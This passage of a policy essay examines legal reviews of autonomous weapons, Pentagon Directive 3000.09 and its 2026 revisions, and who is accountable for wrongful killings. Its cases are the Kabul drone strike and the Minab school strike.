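The reviewer should not approve the missions in which nobody would have the duty, but the second row does not require rejecting the drone itself.

Legal reviews of autonomous weapons probably need a statistician and an engineer with access to the test data, as well as a lawyer. Few lawyers can judge whether 3,000 trials were independent, and a lawyer working alone may take "99% accurate" in the supplier's summary as an answer to the legal question. The lawyer is still needed because few engineers know when the law protects a wounded soldier from attack.

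The review also has to continue after fielding because a drone, unlike a rifle, may get new recognition software every month. States generally accept that a significant change calls for a new review, but the developer has an incentive to call a change minor. It would be safer to specify in advance which changes require a new review, such as a new type of target, a new region or any retraining of the recognition software. A weapon that kept learning after activation would be even harder to review, because the lawyers would be approving behaviour that nobody had yet observed.

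### Few known reviews and little disclosure

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, but outside researchers have usually been able to confirm regular reviews in only about 20 or 30. Some of the rest may hold reviews without making them public. Others may wrongly believe that they need none because they make no weapons, but the duty to review also covers weapons they buy.

Article 36 doesn't require a state to publish its conclusions, and states rarely do. Some secrecy is reasonable, as it is for test results. But two armies could review the same drone and reach opposite conclusions without anyone outside knowing. A state could at least disclose how many reviews it completed, how many led to refusals or restrictions, and which kinds of experts took part.

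### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a policy decision to the legal one. AGORA, an archive of AI policies, holds an unofficial copy of the January 2023 version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" and sets standards for all autonomous weapons. It requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons but does not ban any type.

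People often believe the directive requires more than this. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said in June 2026 that the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". In 2021 an army colonel working on counter-drone weapons said that policy required a person to authorise each engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* called him "simply wrong". The colonel was speaking of the 2012 version, but the 2023 version doesn't require this either, and it explains how to get approval for weapons that need no further operator input. The official's statement may describe what American forces usually do, but it misdescribes the directive.

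The 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24, adding new ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group that advises programmes. Advocates and experts who spoke to Breaking Defense found the additions helpful, though its report noted that they imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an "inadequate response" to the ethical and legal dangers. Both assessments seem right, because a clear procedure helps officials who want to make a careful decision but does not oblige them to refuse any particular kind of weapon.

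### Which weapons need senior approval

A new autonomous weapon needs senior approval unless its intended use falls within one of four exemptions. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no mode meant to operate autonomously. Weapons supervised by an operator are exempt when they defend crewed ships, vehicles or occupied bases from sudden or massed attack, if they target objects, not people. A similar exemption covers the defence of uncrewed craft on operations. The last covers non-lethal means, such as jamming, that apply no physical force to an object.

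| Weapon | Senior approval? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A supervised anti-missile gun on a crewed warship | No | It defends people aboard and aims at objects |
| The same gun, set to fire at swimmers | Yes | The exemption does not cover human targets |
| A drone that can attack only the truck its operator chose | No | It is semi-autonomous |
| The same drone with an added mode for finding launchers | Yes | It now has an autonomous mode |
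| An approved launcher drone sent to hunt radars | Yes, if this is substantially different from the approved use | The approval covered other targets |

These exemptions make sense when seconds matter and few civilians are near. But they probably cover the Patriot in automatic mode, and supervision and defensive use did not prevent it from shooting down friendly aircraft in 2003. Exempt weapons must still go through testing, legal review and the ordinary approvals for buying equipment, but the most senior officials may never consider them, even when similar weapons have a record of firing on friendly aircraft.

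Because the exemptions depend on intended use, a bomb that can choose its own target may still be exempt from senior approval. To limit this, the directive requires officials to document each exemption before development and again before fielding. Commanders then need approval to use or modify the weapon outside the exemption. But someone has to check actual use against the documented intent, and a software setting is easy to change during a war.

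The directive does not cover mines, cyber weapons, or software that is not part of a weapon system. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*, by O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), mentions a missile attack on a school in Iran that killed 175 people, most of them young girls. The technology scholar Kevin Baker argued that Maven, the American targeting software, picked the school because of old information. The school had stopped being part of a military compound by 2016. If Baker is right, a review of the missile alone would have found nothing wrong. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system would require a new definition. Such a definition would bring the software under review, but that would help only if reviewers also asked how people keep the database up to date.

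### Who signs and what they must verify

Three officials must unanimously approve a weapon before formal development, and three must do so again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest US military officer, take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second.

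Before development, officials check that the proposed design leaves room for human judgement. The weapon must also finish engagements within the time and area that the commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator. Officials look at how the design and the plan for using the weapon account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need a test plan, protection against tampering and a preliminary legal review. The supplier of the launcher drone would have to explain at this stage what happens when a crew surrenders, while the design is still easy to change.

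Before a weapon is fielded, several requirements must be met, not just planned for. The weapon must have been tested in realistic conditions, including against what an enemy might do to it. Trained operators must be able to understand its display and switch its functions on and off. Engineers must have shown they can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour, and somebody must be monitoring for changes in its surroundings, data or use. The final legal review must also be complete.

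Neither the Pentagon's chief lawyer nor its director of operational testing signs the approval. Both have representatives in the working group, and the testing director assesses the weapons that office oversees. But the three officials who do sign could approve a weapon despite a critical test report. One argument for this is that somebody has to weigh the risk of the weapon against the risk of fighting without it, and testers are not responsible for winning wars. A sensible compromise would be to require the three officials to give written reasons, which Congress could read, whenever they overrule the testers.

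The directive doesn't state how much risk is acceptable. Its glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not as far as possible. The directive makes the under secretary for research responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, but sets none itself. Two sets of officials could therefore apply the same text and accept error rates that differ by a factor of ten.

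Unintended engagements, under its definition, are also not the same as wrongful ones. An engagement is unintended if it hits people or objects that commanders did not mean to attack, or causes unacceptable incidental harm. If a commander deliberately had the weapon attack every truck on a road, including civilian trucks, the strikes would be wrongful but arguably not unintended. The legal review and the commander's own duties have to prevent such strikes, because reliability tests won't.

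### Changes, prototypes and waivers

An approved weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ substantially from those in the earlier approval. Changes are measured from the approved version rather than the previous update, which is a good rule because small updates can add up to a different weapon. The rule works only if someone keeps the approved version and compares the current one with it.

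The directive counts a weapon as fielded once it is available for operational use, even under a prototype programme, so calling it a prototype does not avoid the procedure. Tests, exercises and experiments don't count as fielding, so there may be disputes about whether a weapon used near a front line is really part of an "experiment".

In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review at the request of any of the officials who would otherwise conduct it. The waiver clause does not mention the separate duties to test the weapon and review its legality, so those duties appear to still apply. The clause sets no expiry date for waivers. A waiver is defensible when troops are dying because they lack a weapon that already exists, but an emergency can last for years, and an army will not easily give up a weapon it has used for a year.

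Congress has added a modest check on waivers. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the secretary to notify the congressional defence committees within 30 days of issuing a waiver. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reasons for the waiver and say how long it should last, and it can include a classified annex. The section also adds legal reviews to the reports that Congress receives on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees will learn of a waiver only after it is issued, perhaps after the weapon has killed someone, but they should at least be able to see repeated waivers for the same weapon.

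DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through or would go through the senior review. Without even a yearly total, the public cannot tell whether officials review many weapons or most programmes qualify for an exemption.

### Britain's approach

Britain has joined Additional Protocol I, so the treaty, as well as its own policy, requires it to carry out legal reviews of weapons. Military lawyers carry out the reviews at several stages of procurement. The government has published a description of the review process, but it does not normally publish the reviews.

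Britain's 2024 policy on military AI is as flexible about the human role as the American directive. The Cove, an Australian Army website, quotes the policy's standard as "appropriate human oversight". The surrounding British doctrine refers to meaningful human control achieved through "context-appropriate human involvement". This goes a little further than the American text because it names control as the aim. But "context-appropriate" leaves the same decision to officials as "appropriate levels" does, and it isn't obvious that a Harpy would pass one test and fail the other. The clearer difference is that the American directive specifies which weapons must go to which officials and what those officials must verify, which makes it easier to tell when somebody has skipped a step.

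### Orders to move faster in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year afterwards. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" of AI. It also requires AI systems to be reliable, robust and controllable, and orders officials to produce standard methods for testing them. The memorandum doesn't tell the Pentagon to abandon its safeguards, but its effect on them will depend largely on which barriers the people rewriting the directive consider unnecessary.

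It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. It does not seem to have published a replacement by early December, so the 2023 version remains the latest public text. The Pentagon could have changed its internal practice without releasing a new version.

In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objecting to the timetable, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warned that a rushed update could compress testing and lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He also warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded American weapon into killing people in an allied country, hoping that the ally would then close its bases to American forces. Reviewers should check whether a weapon can be tricked this way, since the attack could work even if the weapon rarely made mistakes by itself.

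Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, was less worried, telling NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability. Soldiers don't want weapons that might attack them, but that interest protects them better than it protects civilians, and the Patriot shows that an army can trust an unreliable system for years. Senator Mike Rounds made a better case for frequent revision when he said that a policy on this technology may be out of date within six months. An annual review could tighten the rules as well as loosen them.

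On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of drones and robots. He promised to "fuse procurement with operations at scale" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon wants the command running by 1 October 2027 and says it needs legislation. If Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a memorandum of 30 November (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

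Bringing operators and engineers together should help them find faults quickly, because operators can explain a drone's failure to its designers the next day. It also concentrates the pressure to approve weapons. A commander whose task is to field many drones soon is a poor judge of whether one of them should wait for another 3,000 trials. The announcement does not remove the three signatures that the directive requires, but the officials who sign will be dealing with a four-star officer who has a deadline to meet.

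The guidance on counter-drone weapons applies that pressure more directly. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force as saying that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy". A later memorandum, dated 5 November, told senior officials to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone weapons as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Completed legal reviews now go to the Pentagon's chief lawyer through the task force's own legal adviser, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

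There are good reasons to hurry. Drones have been flying over American bases, and refusing a weapon can lead to deaths, just as approving one can. Many counter-drone weapons also target only objects, and some only jam them. The corrected memorandum dropped a line about coordinating a "fielding review", but this may be only tidying up, because the line had assigned the work to a deputy general counsel whose role the correction removed throughout. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change. The rule on recording delays is more troubling because it creates a record of every official who hesitates, and Vincent mentions no matching record of approvals that turn out badly.

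### Writing the review into law

The Pentagon can easily change its own directive. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to put the main safeguards into law through the defence bill for the 2027 financial year. It sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer note that such a law would in effect override a loosened directive.

The Arms Control Association reports that the committee's text would turn the existing review procedure into law and set criteria for testing. Operators would have to be able to supervise the weapons and to intervene or end an engagement. The weapons would also need a fail-safe return to manual control and would have to send their controllers adequate monitoring data. The Pentagon would record the data and logic behind each target selection. It would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, which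 investigators could use after a wrongful killing.

Some of what the committee says goes further than the directive, whose 2023 text lets senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that nobody supervises after launch. Taken at face value, the committee's wording would make it hard to approve a munition like the Harpy. The Pentagon could reply that a self-destruct timer is a method of termination, but a timer doesn't let anyone supervise the weapon. The near-miss records might be the most useful part, because near misses are more common than deaths and can reveal the same faults earlier.

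The text repeats "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining them, so a court or a later administration could read the phrase much as the Pentagon does now. It also urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It would forbid leaving any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon to AI, but it would not stop AI from helping to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have banned.

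On 8 December 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that negotiators had agreed, based on the committee's version and the one the House passed in July. The first two titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) cover procurement and research and testing. Their section headings include standards for autonomous weapons that destroy small drones, autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships and an alternative testing pathway for some programmes, but none mentions the senior review of autonomous weapons, an incident repository or nuclear launch. Section 212 deals partly with the "availability of annual reports" from the operational testing office, which may be a response to the removal of that office's public reports.

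Those headings cannot show whether the negotiators kept the committee's framework. General rules often come much later in a defence act, as the 2026 rule on waivers did, and a heading may give little indication of what its section does. Congress must pass the bill and the president must sign it before it becomes law.

### When a review only ratifies a decision

A review can follow every step and still have no chance of changing the outcome. The order of events is often the easiest sign of this to check. If an army announced a drone's first deployment in March, trained its crews in April and finished the legal review in June, the lawyers could hardly have stopped the deployment. Spending matters too, because a programme is much harder to cancel once a factory is making the weapon.

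If one weapon in ten had a fault serious enough to justify refusal, the chance that 40 in a row had no such fault would be only about 1.5%. So 40 approvals in a row are suspicious, but less so than that figure suggests, because good reviewers may have had faults corrected before the final decision. A better test is whether the reviews led to changes. The 40 files should show some redesigned parts, extra trials or restrictions on use. An instruction to use a drone "in accordance with the law" does not count as a restriction, because it would apply without a review.

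The evidence in the file may also be incomplete or describe a different version of the weapon. Testers may have flown version 4.2 when officials approved version 4.6, or lawyers may have received the supplier's summary without the list of failed attempts. Exemptions and waivers need the same scrutiny. An army may exempt a drone as semi-autonomous even though its software contains a working search mode, or renew an urgent waiver for a third year.

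Reviewers' career concerns can influence a weapon review more than the formal procedure does, as they can for officers who approve strikes. An army that records delays could also record approvals, and a year after each one compare the predicted error rate with what happened. Someone outside the programme should choose the reviewers and decide their promotions.

An inspector could test the review process much as planted false targets are used to test an operator. The inspector would submit an application with a serious hidden fault, such as test results that exclude every flight in bad light, and see whether the reviewers find it. The reviewers should know that some applications are planted, but not which ones. The inspector would have to withdraw the planted application before anyone acted on an approval.

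## Investigating a wrongful killing and deciding who answers for it

An approved weapon can still kill the wrong person, because reviewers missed a fault or accepted an error rate above zero. The army then has to find out what happened, prevent a repeat and decide whether anyone should be punished. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may have broken IHL. The army therefore investigates itself, and the reliability of its findings depends heavily on whether it keeps records that it cannot quietly change.

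### The first hours

Suppose a drone built to find rocket launchers destroys a farm lorry. Every other drone with the same software may have the same fault, so the commander should suspend at least the search mode, in which the drone finds its own targets, before anyone knows the cause. Crews could still use the mode in which an operator chooses the launchers to attack. If the fault might be in something both modes use, such as navigation, the commander should stop using the whole fleet.

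Suspension leaves troops without a weapon they may need, and an enemy could exploit it by inventing incidents. The approved error rate can help the army decide how long a suspension should last. Suppose that, at the approved rate, the missions flown so far would produce an average of 0.1 wrongful engagements. The chance of at least one would then be about 10%, and the chance of two or more about 0.5%. A short suspension to examine the logs is reasonable after one incident, but after two the army should presume that the approved rate is wrong.

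On the day of the killing, somebody outside the unit should receive the logs and a copy of the exact software version the weapon was running. This is because units overwrite recordings to free storage, and engineers who want to help may install a corrected version over the faulty one.

Investigators then need to establish separately what the machine sensed and what people knew. They can replay the sensor data through the same software, changing one input at a time to see which change stops it from selecting the lorry. They should interview the crew before showing them the recording, because people adjust their memories to fit what they see. They also need evidence from the ground, since a log showing a 97% match with a launcher does not prove that the vehicle was one.

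The type of error determines what happens next. Engineers have to fix a false match, and intelligence staff have to fix an outdated target list. If the drone hit a real launcher beside a full apartment block, investigators should examine what the commander knew about the area. Lawyers can then consider charges and compensation, and the officials who approved the weapon should reconsider their decision using the new evidence.

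| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Software version, target profile and match threshold | Whether officials had approved this version |
| Sensor data from before and after the match | What the machine detected and what it overlooked |
| Position, and how the drone calculated it | Whether the drone was really inside its permitted area |
| Mission limits and the estimate of civilians present | What the commander expected |
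| The operator's screen, commands and link status | What a person could have noticed and stopped |
| Encounters that did not lead to an attack | How often the weapon is right |

A drone that dives into its target destroys its own recorder. It could transmit a few images and the match score before impact, unless jamming has cut the link. A hardened recorder might survive, but the enemy could recover it and study the software, as Ukrainian experts did with an unencrypted Russian computer. Encryption reduces that risk. An army should at least keep the launch settings on the ground, which costs almost nothing.

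### Counting near misses

A near miss is an error that could have caused a wrongful engagement but did not, for example when a drone selects a bus as a target and its operator aborts the attack. Counting near misses helps the army estimate how dangerous the weapon would be without an operator.

Suppose a supervised drone encounters 10,000 civilian vehicles and wrongly attacks one, while its operators abort 20 other wrongful attacks. The single attack gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.03 to 5.6 wrongful attacks per 10,000 vehicles, which is too wide to be much use. The software made 21 wrong selections in total, which gives a relatively much narrower interval of 13 to 32 per 10,000. The army needs the second rate before it lets the drone fly unsupervised. Anyone who counted only deaths would expect one wrongful attack per 10,000 encounters, but without operators to abort attacks,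 the drone would probably make about 21.

Operators have to be willing to report near misses. American pilots can confidentially report their own mistakes to NASA, and regulators generally waive penalties for unintentional violations. Armies could offer something similar, and a Senate committee has proposed an American repository that would include near misses. A rise in reports is hard to interpret because the weapon may be getting worse or crews may have become more honest. The count also leaves out cases where the weapon selected a wrong target and nobody noticed.

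### The Kabul drone strike

On 29 August 2021, during the American evacuation of Kabul, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota Corolla outside a family's home. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. The strike killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children, the youngest aged two. CIVIC, a group that works to protect civilians in war, published the victims' names and ages.

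A bombing at the airport had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans a few days earlier, and commanders expected another attack. They had intelligence about a white Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. According to The Intercept (2021), they kept Ahmadi under aerial surveillance for eight hours and mistook his errands for attack preparations.

Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, said that day it had eliminated an imminent threat to the airport. It said secondary explosions indicated that there were explosives in the car. Three days later General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called it a "righteous strike". New York Times reporters then used security-camera footage and interviews to show that Ahmadi had been driving colleagues around and loading containers of water. In September the head of Central Command admitted that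 the drone had hit the wrong target, as Scroll.in's *Afghanistan* recounts.

The military had reason to doubt its first account much sooner. In January 2023 the Times published details of an internal investigation that the newspaper had sued to obtain. Analysts had suspected within minutes that civilians had died, and within about three hours they had concluded that at least three children were dead.

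Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, presented the official findings that November. His team interviewed 29 people, according to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021). Said blamed execution errors, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for existing beliefs. He found no violation of the law of war and no criminal negligence by any individual. He described an "aggregate process breakdown", according to Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021). The strike team had also failed to notice a child just before the strike, according to JURIST's *Military investigation finds US Kabul drone strike caused by errors* (2021). The Pentagon kept the full report classified, and in December it confirmed that it would punish nobody. It had offered the family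 condolence payments and help moving to the United States.

According to Overt Defense's *No Disciplinary Measures Recommended Over Mistaken Kabul Drone Strike* (2021), Said thought it "not unreasonable" to mistake the car for one linked to Islamic State. Because the legal test is what an attacker could reasonably have believed, that judgement largely clears everyone involved. It is harder to reconcile with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target, since the team had eight hours to do so.

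Said also warned against drawing wider conclusions from what he called a "very unique" strike. Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike* finds this narrow focus remarkable, and the criticism seems right. Drone operators routinely watch strangers from the air and infer their intentions, so a safety investigator would want to know how often those inferences are wrong.

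### If a machine had chosen the car

A weapon that looked only for white Corollas would have found far too many in Kabul, so its designers would have had to add behaviour to the target profile, such as stops at suspicious addresses. Pride would not have biased the software towards its first guess, but if it raised a suspicion score at each stop and never lowered it for innocent explanations, Ahmadi's errands would have led to the same result. The weapon would have checked for children only if its designers had included a detector to make it hold fire near them. Such a detector might have spotted the child whom the team missed.

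Suspending the weapon would have been more urgent, because a fleet with that profile could have attacked another Corolla the next morning. The investigation would have been easier in one way, since the log could have been replayed instead of relying on what 29 people remembered. But investigators would have had to judge whether the people who wrote the profile and launched the weapon had reasonable beliefs, because that test can't be applied to software. Some of those people might have done their work years earlier.

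The first public account could easily have been just as wrong. Officials might have cited a high match score the way they cited the secondary explosions, and reporters would still have had to visit the house.

The comparison is least certain on the absence of punishment. Said found that many people had each contributed a little. An inquiry into a machine's choice might find only the operator who switched it on, which would make it easier to blame one person unfairly or to blame nobody.

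### The school in Minab

American and Israeli forces began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. That day a strike on a primary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) gives death tolls of 156 from the local prosecutor and 157 from independent investigators. Other reports go as high as 175.

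In September the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran, a panel of independent experts, found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States was responsible and that the strike was a war crime. The mission concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray hit from an attack on the nearby Revolutionary Guard compound, according to the Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

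*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) summarises an explanation that anonymous sources from the Pentagon's internal review gave Bloomberg. Military records still listed the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven then included it among the sites it recommended attacking on the first day. Some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and the software had cut work on target lists from hours to minutes.

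The error may have been years old. An analyst reportedly realised in 2019 that the site was a school, but recorded this in a tool that did not feed the official target database. This detail needs some caution because its source, *Probe Reveals Reason for US Bombing of Iranian Girls School* (2026), is a forum's copy of an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about Bloomberg's reporting.

| Claim | Support | Denial or gap |
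|---|---|---|
| An American missile hit the school | The UN mission, and Central Command's commander, who testified in May that the strike "correlated" with an American attack | President Trump first blamed Iran, and the administration has not directly accepted responsibility |
| Maven recommended the site | Bloomberg's anonymous sources | The Pentagon has not published its findings |
| The United States acted recklessly | The UN mission | The White House and State Department reject the report |
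| American missiles also killed 22 civilians in the city of Lamerd that day | The UN mission | Central Command denies striking the city |

Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not independently select targets and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. This is compatible with Bloomberg's account, because software can recommend a target that a person then approves. None of these accounts describes an autonomous weapon choosing the school. If they are right, Maven passed on a human mistake and gave people less time to notice it.

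The number of such mistakes is unknown. Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary by Brian Hudson. The monitoring group Airwars tracked about 300 incidents of civilian harm but found it hard to tell whether American or Israeli forces were responsible. Some of those incidents may also have been lawful, so dividing the number of incidents by the number of strikes would not give an error rate. Reports about Maven also do not explain how Israel chose its targets.

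In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) examined the software's early use in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that the software had reduced it. American strikes there also became more frequent in those years, so the software may not have caused the increase.

Hudson objects that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, a French summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Few armies would stop all strikes on the first day of a war, but Central Command could have paused attacks on targets nobody had rechecked in the past year. That would have addressed the likely fault while letting most of the campaign continue.

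The Pentagon has been slower to publish its findings on the Minab strike than on the Kabul strike. Central Command admitted the Kabul mistake after 19 days, and Said presented his findings within ten weeks. Members of Congress demanded the Minab findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but by late October, nearly eight months after the strike, the Pentagon had not announced a release date. Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to wait until after the November elections.

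### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that an autonomous weapon could commit an atrocity for which nobody could fairly be blamed. He imagines an aircraft whose software deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. Blaming its programmers may be unfair, because they may have warned buyers that it could attack the wrong targets, and they cannot predict everything a learning system will do. The commander's orders no longer determine whom the weapon attacks, so blaming the commander becomes less fair as the weapon becomes more autonomous. Blaming the machine achieves nothing, because it cannot suffer punishment.

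Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, whom adults don't fully control and who isn't fully responsible either. He thinks war can be just only if somebody can answer for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

Sparrow's argument applies only when everyone has been careful and the weapon still does something nobody expected. If a supplier conceals failed tests or a commander ignores mission limits, that person is to blame. Ordinary weapons can also fail unexpectedly. If a missile's fin snaps and the missile hits a house, there may be nobody to blame, but few people conclude that missiles are unethical. Sparrow would answer that a broken fin makes no choices, but a weapon that compares an image with a stored profile chooses only in a limited sense, so the comparison with the fin is stronger for today's weapons than for the aircraft he imagined.

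In Kabul, people made every decision, and still nobody was held to blame. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, maintained in *Box V* (2026) that accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. Such control may be necessary, but it was not enough in Kabul. An autonomous weapon could still make accountability harder, because investigators in Kabul could at least examine the reasoning of the people involved.

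The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller replied to Sparrow in 2016 that deaths that are nobody's fault can be tolerable if society has set a fair limit on how often the weapon may fail. Engineers build bridges to similar limits. The people who set the limit answer for it, but they are not guilty of each death within it. This is a good answer if the limit was public and reasonable, but civilians on the other side of a war had no part in setting it.

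### What a commander can answer for

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable when they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. It fits autonomous weapons badly because a machine cannot commit a crime and punishing one would be pointless. The doctrine still applies to commanders whose human subordinates misuse the weapons. A general who knows that a captain keeps launching drones into crowded markets, and does nothing, is responsible for failing to stop the captain.

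A simpler approach is to treat the person who launches the weapon as the attacker. Someone who sends a drone into a valley full of farmers, knowing that one in six of its attacks will be wrong, has taken an obvious and serious risk. The judges at Galić's trial accepted that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The UN mission applied a similar standard to Minab. It found that the United States had acted while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object", according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026).

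Recklessness is harder to prove against one person than against a state. If an analyst knew in 2019 that the site was a school and an officer approved the strike in 2026 without knowing this, neither had both the necessary knowledge and the power to act. The mission also could not question either of them, because it wrote to Washington three times without a reply, according to Shalev. A criminal court would require much stronger proof than "reasonable grounds". The International Criminal Court's statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it.

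A rule that depends on awareness also gives commanders a reason not to read test reports. An army can prevent this by requiring them to sign for the weapon's error rates and limits before each mission. A commander who then ignored the figures could not plead ignorance. But a commander who followed them and launched a well-tested drone over an almost empty road would not be reckless even if the drone killed a family, so a small part of Sparrow's responsibility gap would remain.

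Commanders can answer for a wrongful killing without having committed a crime. Navies often remove captains whose ships collide, even if the captain was asleep at the time. An army could do the same after a wrongful killing, but if it removed commanders regardless of what they did, they would have a strong reason to hide incidents.

### Making the state pay without proving fault

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under a 1907 Hague convention that the United States has joined, a state that violates the laws of land war must pay compensation if the case demands it, and it is responsible for everything its armed forces do. A government therefore cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its software. But the duty to pay applies only if the state violated those laws, so it may owe the victim's family nothing if the attacker made a reasonable mistake, as Said found in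 Kabul.

In *War Torts* (2016), the American law professor Rebecca Crootof argued that states should be liable for the serious violations their autonomous weapons cause, even if no one intended them or was careless. A tort is a wrong, not necessarily a crime, for which the law requires compensation. Many countries already impose liability without fault, called strict liability, on people who use explosives. There is also an international precedent in a 1972 treaty that makes states pay for damage their space objects cause on the ground, regardless of fault.

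Strict liability would spare families from proving what was wrong with secret software. It would also give the army a financial reason to improve the weapon, if payments are large enough. Suppose adding a second sensor to 1,000 drones costs $2,000 per drone and would prevent ten wrongful deaths. On cost alone, the sensors are worth buying only if each death costs the army more than $200,000. American condolence payments in Iraq and Afghanistan were often a few thousand dollars. At that rate, the army would pay far less for the ten deaths than for the sensors.

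Larger payments are possible. In 1996 the United States, without admitting legal liability, agreed to pay $61.8 million, or about $249,000 per victim, to the families of the 248 Iranians killed when the USS Vincennes shot down an airliner. Compensation should come from the weapon programme's budget, since paying it from general taxation gives the people who run the programme little reason to change anything.

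A rich state could treat the payments as a licence to kill, so strict liability must be added to criminal law rather than replace it. Liability limited to autonomous weapons would also encourage armies to add a token human approval and call the weapon something else. It could even push them to use soldiers instead, where soldiers make more mistakes, because the state would owe less compensation. Crootof's later work extends the idea to civilian harm in war more generally, which would remove both incentives but would be much harder to get states to accept.

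### Blaming the nearest operator

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, warned of the opposite problem, in which the nearest human operator takes the blame for a failure they could barely control. This protects the reputation of the machine and its makers. Elish calls it a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. An Army board's recommendation to reprimand a director over a 2003 Patriot shootdown is arguably an example.

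In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, while the safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. There was reason to blame the driver, who had been looking at a phone. But Uber had also designed a job that people do badly, in which one person watched a machine that almost always worked.

Investigators can test whether it is fair to blame an operator by giving other trained operators the same screen, information and time. If 16 out of 20 make the same mistake, punishing the original operator will not prevent the next mistake. If only one does, investigators should look more closely at the original operator's conduct. They must not tell the operators in the test what happened, because people who know that children died find the warning signs much easier to see.

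An army could also use Elish's argument to excuse people who deserve blame. An officer who approves 500 targets without opening a file works in a bad system, but can still refuse to sign. The excuse is much stronger for an operator who had ten seconds and a misleading display than for the senior officer who decided ten seconds was enough.

### Guilt, payment and repair

Much of the confusion after a wrongful killing comes from treating criminal guilt, compensation for the family and repair of the weapon as a single decision. A family that must wait for a conviction may never be compensated, and any fault in the weapon will remain if the case is closed once everyone is cleared of a crime.

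| Question | What has to be shown | Who should decide | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is guilty? | A particular person broke the law with the required knowledge or intent | A court | Often years |
| Who pays? | The weapon caused the harm | A claims office outside the unit | Weeks or months |
| Who must fix the system? | A change would make a repeat less likely | Officials with authority over the faulty part | Starting the same day |

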